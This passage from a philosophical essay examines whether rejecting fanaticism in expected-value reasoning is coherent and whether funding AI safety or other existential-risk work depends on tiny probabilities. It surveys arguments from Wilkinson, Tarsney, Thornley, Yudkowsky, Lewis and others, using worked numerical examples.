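Alternatively, she might say that no payoff at those odds is better than saving one life, or than any good at all, however small. Her rankings then stay the same at every scale, but they become extremely sensitive to probability. Take a series of probabilities rising from one in a million to certainty, in steps as small as one likes. Somewhere in the series there must be two neighbouring probabilities where no payoff at the lower one, however large, is better than any payoff at the higher one, however small, since otherwise a chain of trades would lead back to fanaticism. Harris's *Summary* of Wilkinson's article gives the example of a payoff of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ units, which would have to rank below a ten-millionth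 of a unit with an almost identical probability. In practice, people can't estimate probabilities precisely enough to know which side of such a line they are on.

Critics could reply that fanatics are just as sensitive to tiny changes in probability, because a change from zero to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ can reverse their rankings. Wilkinson answered that going from impossible to possible is a change of kind, while a slight increase in a small probability is only a change of degree. This distinction is reasonable in theory but of little practical help, because nobody can tell an impossible outcome from one with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson also argued that even if both kinds of sensitivity are troubling, people gain little by rejecting fanaticism.

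### The costs of ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of the idea. Smith argues that because people have limited time and can't measure probabilities exactly, a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with zero probability must allow some margin of error. He concludes that they may also ignore outcomes below some small probability.

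Wilkinson objected that the same reasoning applies to the new rule. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, and every rule needs a margin of error, then they may ignore anything below two in a million, then three in a million, and eventually everything. Smith can avoid this by setting the threshold separately for each choice, below the probability of the least likely outcome, but then the threshold no longer rules out fanaticism.

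Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, described several other problems with ignoring small probabilities. The simplest rule, which ignores every outcome below some probability, fails when all the outcomes are unlikely. In a lottery with ten million equally likely results, for example, a person who ignored anything below one in a million would have to ignore every result. One can instead ignore the least likely outcomes up to some total probability, but the ranking of options then depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If a two-in-a-million chance of saving a city is divided into four equally likely outcomes that differ only in the weather that day, each has a probability of one in two million and may be ignored.

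Small risks also add up. If a society ignores a one-in-a-million chance of disaster on a million separate occasions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent.

A better rule, tail discounting, ignores the very best and very worst results of each option, for example the top and bottom 0.01 percent. The rule works the same however anyone divides up the outcomes, and people can still use the ignored results to break ties. But it does not discount small changes to middling probabilities. If the chance of human extinction is 50 percent and a project would lower it by a minuscule amount, the rule still counts both extinction and survival. In this case, as Tarsney pointed out, tail discounting followed by an expected value calculation is exactly as fanatical as expected value theory.

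Monton (2019) gave a different reason for ignoring small probabilities, known as the YOLO ("you only live once") argument. A common defence of maximising expected value is that it works well in the long run, since the average result of many independent gambles settles close to their expected value. Monton replied that a human life is too short for this, because someone who spends it on gambles with minuscule odds will almost certainly die without winning any.

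Wilkinson accepted that this is a good reason to reject fanaticism in decisions about one's own life. He thought it weaker in ethics, which concerns how well the whole world goes and where a great many people are making choices. If they all maximise expected value, some of their gambles will pay off. That depends on the odds. If a million people each take an independent one-in-a-million gamble, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them wins. But if all eight billion people alive take a gamble with odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the chance that anybody wins is about 1 in 10⁹⁰. At such odds, his reply works only if there are vastly more decision-makers. Wilkinson thought it plausible that the universe contains infinitely many, but he admitted that his answer to Monton was not decisive.

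### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson thought his strongest arguments for fanaticism were about events unrelated to the choice at hand. Philosophers first used ancient Egypt as an example against averageism, the view that an outcome is as good as the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their welfare affects whether the child's life would raise or lower the average. It seems absurd that prospective parents would need to study ancient Egypt to decide whether to have a child.

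Wilkinson showed that people who reject fanaticism have a similar problem, which is worst for those who set an upper limit on value. If life in ancient Egypt was wonderful, the world's total value is already closer to the limit and any further gain counts for less, so the right choice today can depend on what happened there. People who reject fanaticism can avoid this by holding that adding the same amount of value to every outcome never changes how options rank, but uncertainty about ancient Egypt can still change the ranking.

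This argument relies on a principle called stochastic dominance, which says that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. The principle is very weak, and almost everyone accepts it. By itself, it does not settle whether to save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number, because the sure option is more likely to save at least one life and the gamble is more likely to save a million.

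The world's total value also includes everything that happened in ancient Egypt, which neither option affects. Suppose uncertainty about the value of those events follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with unusually thick tails, with a 50 percent chance that the true value lies within a million lives' worth of the middle estimate. Saving one life for certain raises the chance that the world's total value reaches that middle estimate by about 3 in 10 million. The gamble raises it by about 5 in 10 million, because it has a one-in-a-million chance of success and the total would otherwise fall short half the time. If the prize is large enough, the gamble also gives a higher chance of reaching every other level, so it is the better option by stochastic dominance.

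Someone who rejects fanaticism may judge the same gamble to be no better than saving the life when she leaves ancient Egypt out of account. Her ranking therefore depends on how uncertain she is about the distant past.

Wilkinson then moved the example to the Indus Valley civilisation of the Bronze Age, about which archaeologists know less. Suppose she could spend years on research and find out exactly how much value there was in that civilisation. Whatever the answer, she would conclude that the gamble is no better than saving one life. She knows this in advance, but she has to rank the gamble higher until she has done the research. Wilkinson called this the Indology Objection and thought that ranking the gamble this way was "deeply irrational", worse than fanaticism.

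These cases may be realistic. Wilkinson cited Tarsney's argument that reasonable uncertainty about how many inhabited planets exist follows a similar curve. If so, people who accept stochastic dominance must favour many gambles with odds as low as one in a billion, and probably lower, whatever they think about fanaticism.

The most serious objection to this kind of argument comes from the philosopher Jeffrey Russell (2023), who built on a result by Zachary Goodsell (2021). Some versions of the Egyptology argument use separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two options never changes which is better. Russell showed that separability contradicts stochastic dominance, so an argument that relies on both cannot be sound.

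The proof uses the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8 and so on without limit. Ticket H gives its holder a play of the game if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and ticket T does the reverse. The tickets have the same chances of the same payoffs, so they are equally good. By separability, they should remain equally good if a copy of H is added to each.

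| Total payoff | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with H and H | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Probability with T and H | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

But T and H together are clearly better, because they yield 2 units in the half of cases where two copies of H yield nothing, and the chances are otherwise the same.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepted this result and proposed a narrower principle that applies only when the added events are statistically independent of both options. Events in ancient Egypt, for example, are independent of almost any choice made today. The same coin decides both copies of H, so they are not independent and the contradiction disappears. The Cauchy example still works, and with stochastic dominance it still leads to fanaticism.

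Wilkinson needed a reason to accept the narrow principle that was not also a reason to accept the broad one. He argued that when the added events are independent, learning how they went leaves a person with the same two options, except that every outcome is better or worse by the same amount. Since nothing relevant to the choice has changed, the ranking shouldn't change either. He also considered a principle limited to additions with finitely many possible values, but rejected it because a choice today might then depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game.

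This repairs the argument, but the narrow principle and stochastic dominance together imply almost everything in expected value theory, including that nobody should be risk-averse about moral value. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to prefer saving 90 lives for certain over a 50 percent chance of saving 200 therefore has a reason to reject the principle.

Fanatics' preferences can also be inconsistent. Two independent St Petersburg games are equally good, and if the payoffs are large enough, fanatics prefer either game to any finite amount for certain. Whatever the first game pays will be finite, so a fanatic who learns the result will wish they had the second game instead. Like the archaeologist, the fanatic knows in advance that their ranking will change whatever the result. This problem arises only for gambles with no upper limit on their payoffs, but it makes the Indology Objection a less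 convincing reason to prefer fanaticism.

### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney distinguished rejecting fanaticism from thinking it wrong to take long shots, though people often assume that the first implies the second. He defined fanaticism as the view that rationality *requires* a person to prefer a tiny chance of a good enough outcome to a sure good. Anti-fanaticism is the view that, for some sure goods and tiny chances, rationality requires preferring the sure good. Permissivism is the view that rationality requires neither preference.

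Tarsney took his practical example from Bostrom, who estimated in 2013 that a future interstellar civilisation could support at least 10⁵² digital lives. If that estimate has even a 1 percent chance of being right, raising the probability of such a future by 10⁻³⁰ is worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation. This suggests giving up opportunities to do enormous good for a change in probability that nobody could ever detect. Tarsney thought that people who object to gambles with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of success would object to this just as strongly.

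The example differs from Pascal's mugging in that humanity might survive even if a particular donor does nothing. Extinction has some substantial probability, and a donation might lower it very slightly, just as one vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning an election that could go either way. Tarsney concluded that a useful anti-fanatical rule would have to limit the weight of small *changes* in probability, whatever the starting probability.

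He then proved that such a rule leads to problems. Under the rule, there must be some sure improvement and some small probability for which the sure improvement is always better than moving that much probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however far apart the two outcomes are. The following example uses only three equally likely cases to keep the numbers small. Each figure is the number of lives saved in that case. Every trade adds one to the number saved in all three cases, then subtracts four from the number saved in one of them.

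| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After the first trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After the second trade | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After the third trade | 3 | 3 | 3 |

After three trades, four lives saved for certain have become three. A one-in-three chance of a large loss is not small, but the same pattern works with a million cases. Someone who always prefers saving one more life for certain to avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of a large loss would go from 1,000,001 lives saved for certain to 1,000,000 after a million trades. She would consider each trade an improvement, although the result is plainly worse than the start.

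To avoid this, she would have to deny one of three modest principles: that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, that any outcome could be at least slightly better, or that preferences should not run in a circle. Tarsney did find a rule that fully respects anti-fanatical intuitions. It compares two options from their worst results to their best and ignores any advantage confined to a small enough range of probability, but it produces circular preferences. He did not rule out accepting them, since a person who ignores differences below 10⁻¹⁵ would need at least 10¹⁵ steps to complete a circle, but he considered them a serious drawback.

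The result does not establish fanaticism, because to get even a weak version of it, Tarsney had to assume that a rational person can rank any two options, which he was inclined to reject. He preferred a form of permissivism that lets people have no settled preference between a sure good and a long shot. Such a person can refuse long shots for a very long time. In the million-trade example, she could take the sure improvement 999,999 times, treating each choice as settling her preference, and would have to refuse only the last trade. Tarsney admitted that the only reason he had given to prefer this view to fanaticism was that fanaticism is counterintuitive, and he left Wilkinson's arguments for another occasion.

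### Whether strong longtermism needs fanaticism

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" by Greaves and MacAskill, now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, has a section on the worry that its argument is fanatical.

They gave two responses. First, drawing on Wilkinson and on Beckstead and Thomas, they said that denying fanaticism also has implausible consequences, so perhaps people should be fanatical on balance. Second, they said that the probabilities in their argument may not be small enough to cause the problem. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives the example of choosing between helping many people with near-certainty and spending $1 billion on the safety of superintelligent AI, for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

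The second response supports their case better than the first. At $4,000 per life, $1 billion spent on bednets would save about 250,000 people. On the paper's most restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction is worth a billion lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many. Even someone who ignored every probability below one in a million could accept that comparison. Whether 1 in 100,000 is realistic is an empirical question.

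The case is weaker for individuals, to whom Greaves and MacAskill also apply their view. If the effect is proportional to the money, a donor who gives $10,000 to the same cause has about a 1-in-10-billion chance of making the difference. Anyone who favours that donation over bednets on expected value grounds has to take such odds seriously. This is still a much weaker commitment than fanaticism, which applies to every probability above zero. A donor could act on a 1-in-10-billion chance and refuse a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, although she would then have to set a threshold somewhere and accept the problems that come with it.

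### Who endorses fanaticism

Few of these philosophers actually endorse fanaticism, and several of them mainly show that it is costly to deny.

| Philosophers | Position on fanaticism |
|---|---|
| Wilkinson | Endorses it, and finds expected value theory more plausible because it implies fanaticism |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Suggest that people should perhaps accept it on balance, but also argue that their case may not need it |
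| Beckstead and Thomas | Do not commit themselves, and find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods |
| Russell | Gives arguments on both sides without committing himself |
| Tarsney | Rejects anti-fanaticism, and recommends permissivism to people who find fanaticism counterintuitive |
| Monton | Rejects it, and would ignore small enough probabilities |

Beckstead opposed fanaticism in his 2013 doctoral thesis, but his position has since shifted. Ten years later, he and Thomas presented fanaticism as one of several unattractive options, though they were not inclined to avoid the choice by giving up transitivity.

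Fully accepting fanaticism does not settle what anyone should fund. Harris's example is lobbying governments to reduce their nuclear arsenals, which has only a tiny chance of preventing the worst nuclear wars. Wilkinson's arguments strengthen the case for such work, but only if its potential impact is large enough.

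## Which probability counts: the catastrophe, the project or the single contribution

In Greaves and MacAskill's example, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a single donor's $10,000 has a 1-in-10-billion chance. Someone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities could mean either of these figures, or the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

### One programme, three probabilities

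Suppose the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe is 10 percent, and $10 billion of research would lower it to 9 percent. The money is divided into 10,000 grants of $1 million, each contributing equally to the reduction. These figures are invented, and they are optimistic. At the odds in Greaves and MacAskill's example, each dollar would reduce the risk by only a hundredth as much.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value in the example |
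|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | How likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe | 1 in 10 |
| Project probability | How likely the whole field is to prevent the catastrophe | 1 in 100 |
| Marginal probability of a $1 million grant | How much one grant lowers the probability of catastrophe | 1 in 1 million |
| Marginal probability of a $100 donation | How much one small gift lowers it | 1 in 10 billion |

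A critic who calls the odds tiny and an advocate who calls them large may therefore agree on every number.

A donor who ignores any chance of one in a million or less would fund the whole programme, because 1 in 100 is 10,000 times her limit. If someone offers her the grants one at a time, she refuses each of them, so she funds nothing and the risk stays at 10 percent.

Someone who maximises expected value doesn't have this problem. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the programme saves 80 million lives in expectation and each of its 10,000 grants saves 8,000. The total is the same whether she considers the grants together or separately.

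Real grants do not contribute equally. Most may achieve nothing, and a few may matter a great deal. But if nobody can tell in advance which will matter, one in a million is still a fair estimate for each.

### Thornley's coin

Advocates often reply to the charge of Pascalian reasoning by saying how large the risk is, as Brennan did in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Their estimates are probabilities of catastrophe, the first row of the table.

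The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) that this reply fails. ("P(doom)" is the field's term for the probability of catastrophe.) He imagined that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a 1-in-a-bajillion chance that he is telling the truth, but the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you object that this looks like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 percent.

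Nobody would hand over a wallet because of that reply. The coin is very likely to land tails, but handing over the wallet is very unlikely to change how it lands, and Thornley held that only the probability of changing the outcome determines whether the offer is a mugging. The size of a risk limits how much anyone can lower it, since a 10 percent risk can fall by at most 10 percentage points, but a large risk does not show that anyone can lower it at all.

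A reader commenting on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* defended the advocates, saying that people who cite a high probability of catastrophe are usually discussing what society or the US government should do, and take it for granted that strong action would help. The person who replied, apparently Thornley, accepted this for governments but said he had mostly seen the argument used to reassure individuals who worried that they were being mugged into working on AI safety. That use assumes that if the risk is high, the individual has a high chance of averting it, which he considered far too doubtful to leave unstated.

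Thornley nevertheless concluded that work on AI safety is not a Pascal's mugging, because an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is "high, or at least high enough". He wrote that the outcome is still uncertain and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence these leaders through intermediaries. A commenter added that policymakers are fairly easy to meet, and that many in both American parties already distrust large technology companies.

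This is the weakest part of his case. A chain of acquaintances shows that influence is possible, but not how likely it is. Many other people are also within four steps of a president, and they cannot all have a large influence on what he does. Thornley put the odds at far better than 1 in a bajillion, but odds of 1 in a trillion would also fit that description.

### Making things worse

Another reader objected that the stranger in the alley can only help or do nothing, whereas someone who works on AI safety might also cause the catastrophe. This reader thought that most people in the field believe some respected projects increase the danger but disagree about which ones. Someone, again apparently Thornley, replied that people should indeed consider the chance of causing a catastrophe along with the chance of averting one.

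In the example, a grant might have a 3-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 2-in-a-million chance of causing it. The net effect is still a reduction of one in a million, but it now depends on two numbers that nobody can estimate precisely. If the true figures are reversed, the grant does harm. Funding more grants doesn't help if the donors have all made the same mistake, for instance by backing research that also makes AI more powerful. In that case, the $10 billion would raise the risk from 10 to 11 percent.

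A commenter on Gregory Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) proposed that an argument for doing something should be ignored as a Pascal's mugging if it supports the opposite equally well. Pascal's mugger fails this test because an unseen "anti-mugger" might reward people who refuse to pay. In the commenter's hypothetical AI case, human-level AI has only a 1-in-a-trillion chance of arriving in the next 200 years, and nobody can tell whether research done now would make it safer or more dangerous. The commenter argued that such a risk can be ignored because nobody knows how to act on it, not because it is unlikely. By this test, a donor doesn't need a large chance of making a difference, but she does need some reason to think her money is more likely to help than to harm.

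### Yudkowsky's rule for large projects

Thornley considers the individual's probability of success, while Yudkowsky considers the project's. In a clarification he added to his 2013 disavowal, Yudkowsky wrote that his rule against multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts applies to "large-scale projects and lines of historical probability". He saw nothing Pascalian in a small probability of success per dollar, because any large effort that either succeeds or fails will have one. In his view, funding a project would be Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to end discussion of spending the money on a different risk.

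A reader asked Yudkowsky to suppose that MIRI reduces existential risk by a non-tiny probability, but that a $100 gift raises MIRI's chance of success by only a tiny amount. The reader asked whether it would be a mistake to give the $100 because of the good it would do if it made the difference. Yudkowsky answered that it would not be Pascal's wager, and the reader gave MIRI $100.

Yudkowsky's rule has two steps. A donor first asks whether the whole project has a reasonable chance of success. If it does, she uses marginal probabilities to compare it with other projects that reduce existential risk. In the example, the field passes the first step because its chance of success is 1 in 100, so a $100 donation is acceptable even though its own chance of making the difference is 1 in 10 billion. For the second step, Yudkowsky would measure every project by how much each dollar raises the probability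 of an "OK outcome", which he defined as a happy intergalactic civilisation. Because this payoff is the same for every project, no project can rank higher by claiming a larger one.

The rule depends on what counts as a project. If one organisation spends $50 million of the field's $10 billion and does a proportional share of the work, its chance of preventing the catastrophe is 1 in 20,000. That is a tenth of the 1 in 2,000 chance that Yudkowsky refused for a long-term project. The organisation would need to spend $500 million to reach 1 in 2,000.

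Yudkowsky would probably have rejected this calculation. In the 2013 thread *Pascal's wager is defined by low probabilities not by large payoffs*, he wrote that some people give friendly AI a large chance of being important but MIRI only a tiny chance of being instrumental in creating it, which he called "a wrongheaded attempt at modesty". His objection was more reasonable when hardly anyone worked on the problem, since one organisation could then make up most of the project. But in a field of 10,000 equal grants, each grant's share is small because of arithmetic, not modesty.

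His critic in the same thread objected that MIRI's staff may believe their work has a good chance of saving the world, but a donor who doesn't share their confidence has to use her own estimate. She might think there is only a 1-in-1,000 chance that the field is right about its own effect, and that otherwise it achieves nothing. For her, the project probability is then 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, and a $1 million grant has a 1-in-a-billion chance of making the difference. She could follow Yudkowsky's rule and still refuse to give.

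The critic thought even the institute's backers lacked such confidence, citing the investor Peter Thiel, who contributed only a small fraction of his income. This is weak evidence, since people with many interests rarely give most of their income to one cause, however much they believe in it. But the critic was right that the recipient's estimate can't settle whether a donation is Pascalian.

### Voting and other everyday long shots

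People often act on small chances of making a difference without anyone accusing them of Pascalian reasoning. In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (2012), Robert Wiblin, a writer in the effective altruism movement, estimated that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1-in-100,000 and a 1-in-10-million chance of swinging the result. People may say that this chance is too small or that the candidates are too similar, but Wiblin had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning simply because it combines a low probability with a high payoff.

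Wiblin guessed that a talented person who devoted their life to averting a global catastrophe would have a chance one or two orders of magnitude lower, or between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. He thought the payoff was larger by many more orders of magnitude, and he could find no point between the two cases where people should stop trusting expected value. He also described a problem with thresholds. One person might have to refuse a project because her chance of success is too low, while a group of 100 people, with about 100 times the chance, could go ahead with it.

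In 2015, Wiblin gave an illustrative calculation of the kind he thought people in AI safety make. He assumed a 10 percent chance that humanity creates superintelligent AI within 100 years, and a 30 percent chance that people can make it safe if they work harder and earlier. He also assumed that a team of five who start now and spend their whole careers on the problem improve the odds of solving it by 1 percent of that 30 percent. Multiplying these gives the team a 0.03 percent chance of making the difference. Each member's share is 0.006 percent, or about 1 in 17,000, which is about sixty times one in a million. Wiblin said it would be completely reasonable to find the numbers far too optimistic, but he wanted critics to dispute them instead of calling the work a Pascal's mugging.

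One reader of Thornley's argument rejected the comparison with voting, on the grounds that democracy only works if most people vote, so each voter helps to maintain the system even when their vote doesn't change the result. The reader also thought cancer research was a poor comparison, because it produces several useful breakthroughs every year, whereas in AI safety it is harder both to make a difference and to know whether one has. Another reader answered that each vote changes the totals, which politicians take into account, so a vote has a tiny effect on something very large even when it isn't decisive.

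Lewis made the most detailed case that people already act on such odds. He suggested one in a million as a cautious limit. Above it, he thought, nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging. He left open what to do about much smaller probabilities, such as 1 in 10⁶⁰. His examples were:

- **Airliners.** By his estimate, an engine fails on somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 flights, and a failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners can nevertheless fly on one engine, and pilots plan for a failure before each take-off. A pilot who skipped one briefing would almost certainly get away with it, but people admire the pilots who never do.
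- **Elections.** One estimate gives a voter a chance of between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters, depending on how close the election is. In an election with more than 10 million voters, the chance falls below one in a million. Anyone who ignored such odds could not justify voting by the chance of deciding the result.
- **Asteroids.** Lewis put the chance of a collision that would devastate the planet at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century. Most people are still glad that astronomers look out for one.

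He granted that some of these precautions may be excessive, but argued that this would be because their costs exceed their expected benefits, not because the probabilities are too small to consider.

The examples use different kinds of probability. For voters and volunteers, it is the small chance that one person makes the difference, while for asteroids it is the chance of the disaster itself. In 2022 a commenter told Lewis that the natural worry about work on existential risk is that one's chance of changing the outcome is negligible, rather than that the catastrophe is improbable. Thornley made the same point four years later.

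The philosopher Richard Chappell suggested that the size of a probability matters less than the evidence behind it. He thought that if good statistical models showed that a new asteroid-tracking programme had a 1-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, people should use that figure in their calculations like any other. He considered a probability Pascalian if somebody had more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis agreed that this matters, but he preferred to lower a doubtful estimate first and then take the result at face value. For example, someone who finds the case for AI risk outlandish could divide the estimate by 100 and see whether the work is still worthwhile.

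On this view, the case for AI safety work is weaker than the case for voting. Statistical models based on past elections can estimate the chance of a decisive vote, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. A commenter on Lewis's post described estimating the value of a year's work on AI safety by multiplying five factors, each uncertain by an order of magnitude. Together, these errors could make the answer wrong by a factor of 100,000, enough to reduce the grant's chance from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

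### When contributions can be grouped

Lewis admitted that his limit faces a familiar problem, since the size of a risk depends on how one divides it. He estimated that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million risk of serious injury. Someone who did it every day for 80 years would have about a one-in-five chance of serious injury. He therefore revised his limit so that a probability is not Pascalian if it reaches one in a million on "at least one reasonable way to slice it", but this leaves open which ways are reasonable.

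The thresholds that philosophers have proposed differ so much that the choice of group matters for some and not for others.

| Proposed by | Threshold | Whole field, 1 in 100 | $1 million grant, 1 in 1 million | $100 donation, 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, eighteenth century | 1 in 10,000 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Condorcet, eighteenth century | 1 in 144,768 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
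| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Counts | Counts | Counts |

Buffon chose his figure because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable people usually ignore. Monton regards the threshold as a matter of personal judgement, within reason. Even the chance that a one-dollar gift to the field would make a difference is above Monton's threshold.

Petra Kosonen (2023) concluded in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. But in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview about her work, she called the "No Difference Argument" the strongest of the objections she considered. It involves ignoring unlikely *situations* instead of unlikely outcomes. In the example, when the donor makes the last of the 10,000 grants, there is a 9 percent chance that the catastrophe happens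 whatever she does and a 90.9999 percent chance that it doesn't happen whatever she does. There is a 0.0001 percent chance that her grant decides the matter. If she ignores that last possibility, she has no reason to give.

Kosonen replied that this rule has disastrous results when many people follow it. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and there are many defence systems, each with a small cost to use and a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. Ten million of them would be almost certain to stop the asteroid, but if each operator ignores one-in-a-million chances, nobody fires. Kosonen argued that people who ignore small probabilities must either find a way to take one another's choices into account or accept that their rule is implausible. Any such way would also apply to existential risk, because the effective altruism movement as a whole has a reasonable chance of making a difference.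 According to the Global Priorities Institute summary, her conservative estimate for $1 billion spent on AI safety was at least as high as the figure in Greaves and MacAskill's example.

A commenter on that summary asked why a donor should care about a collective probability. Someone who judges actions by their consequences compares the results of her own options, and "everyone gives" is not one of them. She could follow the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it, but she can't choose what others do. She could also treat her choice as evidence of what similar people will choose, but the commenter doubted that this would make enough difference unless she counted similar beings across a vast universe.

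This is a serious objection to the claim that the group's probability is what counts for an individual. But using the group's probability does not justify every long shot. Suppose Pascal's mugger approaches a billion people, and each thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he has magic powers. If he is lying to one of them, he is lying to all of them, so the chance that they achieve anything by all handing over their wallets is still one in a trillion. The chances of the asteroid defences add up because one can hit when another misses.

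AI safety grants may succeed or fail separately, but they will all fail together if the whole field has misunderstood the problem. Any estimate of the probability that the project as a whole succeeds has to allow for this. In a paper on whether anyone can predictably affect the far future, Tarsney (2023) found that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Grouping many donors' contributions does not raise such a probability if it is one they all share, such as the chance that humanity will settle other galaxies.

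A donor could still abuse grouping by placing a hopeless grant among 9,999 good ones and pointing out that the group has a 1-in-100 chance. Yudkowsky's second step prevents this by comparing what each dollar adds, which would rank the hopeless grant below the others. The comparison works only if every project aims at the same outcome. If the group were "anything that might improve the future" and she ranked its members by expected value, the research in Wilkinson's Dyson's Wager could come first despite odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, because success would be so valuable. She would then be acting on fanatical odds even though the group had passed the threshold.

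A commenter on Lewis's post suggested grouping by person instead of by project, so that people who ignore small probabilities would add up the effects of all their future choices and apply the threshold to the total. A person has about a 1 percent lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, and wearing a seatbelt lowers it considerably, so even someone with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would have a good reason to wear one. The same threshold could exclude a career in AI safety. The commenter thought it plausible that the average person working directly on the problem has a better than one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction, but expected that chance to fall as more people joined.

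This rule is clear, and it explains why looking both ways before crossing the road is different from paying a mugger. But it brings back the problem that Wiblin described. Under the rule, a foundation with $10 billion should fund all 10,000 grants, while 10,000 donors with $1 million each should fund none, although the money would achieve the same thing in both cases.

One could avoid this by making the group as large as it can realistically be. A commenter on a series of posts about tiny probabilities imagined that humanity spends $70 billion on existential risk over 20 years, enough for ten million grants of $7,000. The commenter thought the money would be well spent if each grant had a 1-in-10-million chance of saving humanity, or a 1-in-a-billion chance, which would give the grants together about a 1-in-100 chance. At 1 in a trillion, the combined chance would be about 1 in 100,000, and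 the commenter was much more sceptical, because humanity could spend the whole budget and still almost certainly achieve nothing. Imagining more donors wouldn't raise the combined chance, since the budget already includes all the money. The commenter admitted that the idea was rather arbitrary, and someone still has to decide how low the combined chance can go.

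## Whether the two positions contradict each other

Suppose an advocate and a fanatic agree that a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The advocate says she would not work on it. The fanatic holds that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite payoff would make the gamble better than the sure good. To contradict him, she has to believe that for some sure good and some probability above zero, no finite payoff is large enough. Turning down one gamble with one payoff doesn't commit her to that. She has also said only what she would do, while his claim is about which option is better.

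Suppose $1 billion could either save about 250,000 people with bednets or fund a project with a one-in-a-million chance of securing the 10¹⁴ future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate. The project is worth 100 million lives in expectation, 400 times as many as the bednets. Someone who buys the bednets anyway departs from expected value theory. But if she would choose the project if it could secure 10²⁰ lives at the same odds, her choice is consistent with fanaticism.

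### Four reasons to refuse

Whether she contradicts the fanatic therefore depends on why she refuses. The advocates' statements suggest at least four reasons.

One reason AI risk advocates give for rejecting Pascalian reasoning is that better options exist, as Bensinger argued when he compared one-in-a-million interventions with one-in-a-thousand ones. A fanatic would agree, since a higher chance of the same payoff is better on any sensible theory. But expected value theory would favour the less likely intervention if its payoff were more than a thousand times larger. Yudkowsky avoided this problem in his 2013 post *Pascal's Muggle* by considering only impacts "no larger than the size of the known universe".

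Other statements express distrust of the probability estimate itself. Brennan thought that people only confuse themselves when they reason about odds of 1 in a billion, and Yudkowsky objected to arguments that work however small the probability is. A fanatic can accept both points, because fanaticism does not say how anyone could know a probability. Yudkowsky's objection applies to someone who raises the stakes after hearing the odds. If the stakes stay at 10¹⁴ lives, the project is expected to save more lives than the bednets only if its chance of success is above 1 in 400 million, and evidence could show that the chance is lower.

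A probability can be uncertain without being negligible. If the advocate thinks the chance is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a trillion, she should put it at about one in two million. Not knowing whether an action helps or harms is a worse difficulty, which longtermist philosophers treat as a separate objection called cluelessness. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, Greaves and MacAskill considered five versions of it, including the objection that the probabilities are arbitrary or imprecise, and concluded that none undermines strong longtermism. An advocate who distrusts tiny estimates may therefore disagree with Greaves and MacAskill about cluelessness without disagreeing with Wilkinson about fanaticism.

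She might also refuse because chasing tiny chances is a bad way to run a life. Yudkowsky mainly states this view in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, the post in which he disavowed Pascalian reasoning. He doubted that a "doubly-clever" argument for acting anyway would work. On that argument, if everyone in a position to do something important modestly gives only a tiny probability that their view of the world is sane, multiplies it by the huge impact, and acts, then on average worlds in danger get saved. He thought a physicist who really believed chain reactions had only a tiny chance of being important would go off and "try to invent better refrigerators".

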